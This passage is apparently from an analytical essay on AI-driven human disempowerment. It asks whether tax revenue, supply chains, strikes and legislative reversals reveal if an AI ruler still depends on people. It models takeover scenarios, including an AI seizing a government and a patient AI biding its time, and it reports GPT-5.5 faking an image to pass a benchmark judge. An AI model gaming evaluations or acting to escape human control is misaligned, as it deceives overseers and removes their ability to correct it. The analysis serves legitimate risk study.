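They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may grow richer, and public services and tax revenues may both improve, while people's share of influence shrinks. The revenue test would then mislead in the opposite direction, because revenue would rise as citizens lost influence. In the absolute version, people can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities because AI systems outbid them.

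The argument simplifies the history, because states did not build schools only to get productive workers. Agustina Paglayan, a political scientist whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, traces public schooling partly to rulers who wanted to teach obedience after violent conflict. A ruler with that motive might keep the schools open after it stopped needing the workers, though people might not like what the schools taught.

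The strongest objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects movements, counter-movements and serious conflict, and thinks much of this could come before the most advanced AI does. People may rebel because they expect to lose power, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

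This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that states that held back would fall behind their rivals. But Jedlička is right that early resistance deserves more attention, since a strike hurts a ruler only while it needs the strikers. He gives reason to expect resistance but doesn't show that it would succeed.

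### What oil states show

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about the incentives of governments and companies. Their premise is that powerful actors invest in people mainly because people make them money. A state that wants more income tax builds schools, roads and fair courts, while a company that needs skilled staff offers high pay. If AI does the work more cheaply, both lose their main reason to invest. People then lose the earnings and bargaining power that let them make demands.

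The main evidence comes from rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources instead of their people's work. Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in the OECD's mostly rich member states in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when other governments' sources of revenue look more like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

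That indicator would be useful for measuring dependence, but it does not measure influence. Norway, the best-known resource-rich state that stayed accountable, would fail it. Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people have benefited. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was already a stable democracy with capable officials when it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

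Oman and Equatorial Guinea are harder to explain by incentives alone. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and an autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. The measures differ slightly, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt.

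Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a state with advanced AI. Using Mann's term, they expect such a state's infrastructural power to grow so much that it could spot nearly every major threat, while drones could make an armed uprising hopeless. They also point out that a ruler who gives in to pressure can return to repression later.

Norway suggests that good institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on its people. It doesn't show what happens when a state no longer depends on them at all, because Norwegians still earned wages, paid other taxes and staffed the army and the oil industry. The worst oil states are imperfect precedents for the same reason, since their rulers still need some people, such as the guards who protect Equatorial Guinea's president.

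The claim that such governments would have no reason to fund schools also has a gap. If a ruler takes a third of all income, as in Olson's example, and one coin spent on schools raises people's incomes by four coins, the ruler gets back 1.33 coins. This is true whether the ruler's other income is nothing or 9,700 coins. Being rich makes a ruler less vulnerable to a tax strike, but it doesn't make education a bad investment. Education becomes a bad investment if AI makes human work so cheap that schooling hardly raises anyone's earnings, or if AI offers a better return and the ruler can't afford both. Drago and Laine expect the first of these, so their conclusion depends on AI replacing almost all valuable human work, not just on a change in who pays the taxes.

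### A state with nothing to tax

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a future in which the state may want revenue but be unable to get it. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome. He assumes that AI will automate thinking, not manual work, so people who lose their jobs cannot move up to more demanding work. Humanoid robots, which he treats as a separate development, could then take over physical tasks.

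Income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed welfare payments. The government would have to turn to taxes on companies and capital. Carvalho expects it to "strike a deal" with the AI industry, which would gain a say over what the government funded. Governments outside the United States would find these taxes even harder to collect, since American AI companies could record their profits in tax havens.

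Carvalho then argues that AI could end the mutual dependence between classes. European elites shared power and wealth in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes endangered them and stopped production. If machines did the work, elites would have less to fear from unrest and less to gain from healthy, educated workers. He thinks the result could be worse than feudalism, because a feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith.

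In his most extreme example, a family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots. The robots grow the family's food and cotton and do its cooking and cleaning. When the family sold cars and spent the proceeds, it paid corporate, payroll, income and consumption taxes. Now it sells nothing and hires nobody, so there are no transactions to tax.

Low tax revenue would therefore have a different cause in this future. Kulveit, Drago and their co-authors worry about futures in which the state can neglect its people because it has other income. In this future, the state has lost control of the rich. An observer who saw only that tax receipts had collapsed could not tell whether the ruler did not need taxes or was no longer obeyed.

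Carvalho's example has two weaknesses. First, a state can tax people who sell nothing. William I taxed land by the hide whether or not its holder sold anything, and a modern government could tax a self-sufficient estate on its land or electricity. Whether the owners paid would be a good test of the government's power to enforce its orders. Second, the family would have trouble becoming self-sufficient, because its robots would need chips and it would have to sell something to buy them. Carvalho himself reports that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, made 92% of the world's advanced processors.

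He accepts that cheap, widely available AI would reduce the power of the leading companies. But it would not make the classes depend on each other again, because it could replace workers just as well.

### What could replace revenue as evidence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how well democratic processes still affect outcomes. These measures could track a gradual loss of human influence. To find out whether people could still stop an AI ruler, an observer would also have to examine what it physically needs and who can overrule it.

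| Evidence | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off electricity to its computers | Whether anyone outside can stop it acting | It may have hidden generators, or own a power station but not the fuel supply |
| Who makes its chips | Whether it can grow and replace worn-out hardware | Its existing chips may last for years |
| Who repairs its machines and power lines | Whether it can survive ordinary breakdowns | The need is invisible until something breaks |
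| Whether supplies continue when people refuse to provide them | Whether it depends on human consent | Nobody may refuse, or not for long enough |
| Whether a court, parliament or other human body can reverse its decisions | Whether people have the last word | It may give way only on matters it does not care about |

If an AI can supply its own electricity, chips and repairs, that is evidence that it can do without people, but not that it governs them. An AI with its own mines and factories on a remote island might have no subjects. To show that an AI governed a country, an observer would need evidence that people across it obeyed orders they disliked, such as an order to leave their homes. Revenue was a convenient test because a single payment could show both what the ruler needed and whom it could reach.

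Stocks can hide dependence for a long time. Suppose an AI has a million chips, 10% of the working ones fail each year, and it can't get any more:

1,000,000 × 0.9⁵ = about 590,000 chips after five years

The AI would lose capacity throughout, but it could do a great deal in five years. Chips would limit how long it could operate, much as food limited how far an ancient army could march.

The average level of automation is also a poor guide. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, describes the danger point as the automation of industries that can together sustain an economy without humans. Between them, those industries must cover every essential task. If machines did 99% of the work but only people could replace a failed transformer, the system would stop once enough transformers had failed.

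But the people who replaced transformers might bargain only for themselves. An AI that depended on 20,000 technicians could pay them generously and neglect everyone else, much as William exempted his barons' home farms from the geld and left peasants to pay. A ruler's dependence on a few specialists would protect the rest of the population only if the specialists were willing to bargain for them too.

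A strike would be the clearest test of consent, provided it lasted longer than the stocks. If a data centre has three weeks of fuel, a two-week strike by fuel drivers would not affect its output and might persuade everyone that the drivers were unnecessary. Without a strike, uninterrupted supplies are no better evidence that a ruler is independent of its subjects than Germany's steady receipts from occupied France were.

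The power to reverse a decision is closest to what most people mean by being in charge, but counting reversals would not measure it. If a parliament reversed none of an AI's last thousand decisions, the decisions might have been good, or the members might have known that the AI would ignore a reversal. Kulveit and colleagues raise the further possibility that politicians will come to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to write the laws, and even to tell them what the law is. The politicians could then keep a real veto and never see a reason to use it.

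The best evidence would be a reversal that the AI had opposed, that took away something it valued, and that was still in force a year later. A patient AI might still pass this test by accepting a real loss while it waited for people to become less necessary. An observer would have to repeat the test, preferably with advisers who did not rely on the same system.

### How much work still needs people

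AI can now do a substantial share of the paid work that people do at a computer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of AI agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, data analysis and product design. According to Epoch AI, the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to Scale AI, which helped develop the index.

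Human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the agent's work at least as good.

| Date | Highest automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 38 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 99 |

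The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November one from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's figure is for the model working at high effort. For comparison, Anthropic reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A rate of 41.3% does not mean AI could replace 41.3% of remote workers, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. An employee also has to find out what needs doing, talk to colleagues and deal with the consequences of last month's mistakes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, provides some evidence on this by testing models on its own staff's regular tasks. In October 2026 the two leading models met 65% of its scoring criteria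 on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two strongest, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The work is also hard to check. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had accepted 6.25%. In one project GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge could detect this only by opening the underlying 3D model. A ruler that relied on AI to check other AI's work might therefore overestimate how well it could manage without people.

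The index covers only remote work, so it leaves out nearly everything that keeps a data centre running. Physical production still depends heavily on people and on a few companies. Carvalho reported in January 2025 that TSMC made 92% of advanced processors. Samsung made the rest, and only ASML, a Dutch company, made the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC and ASML each employ tens of thousands of people. These figures are nearly two years old and measure the industry's concentration, not how many of its jobs a robot could do. People also build and repair power stations, transmission lines and cooling systems.

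Anthropic reports that its newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and made substantial progress on robotics evaluations. But designing a device is a long way from running the factory that makes its parts, and Drago and Laine expect robotics to hold back the transformation of the physical economy.

An AI that seized a government today would still need people to make its chips and keep the power on, but it might not need to tax them. It could sell AI services abroad, pay engineers and technicians from the proceeds, and let the old taxes lapse. The revenue test could therefore fail well before machines could replace those workers. Until then, the AI's payroll would be better evidence of whom it depended on than its tax receipts.
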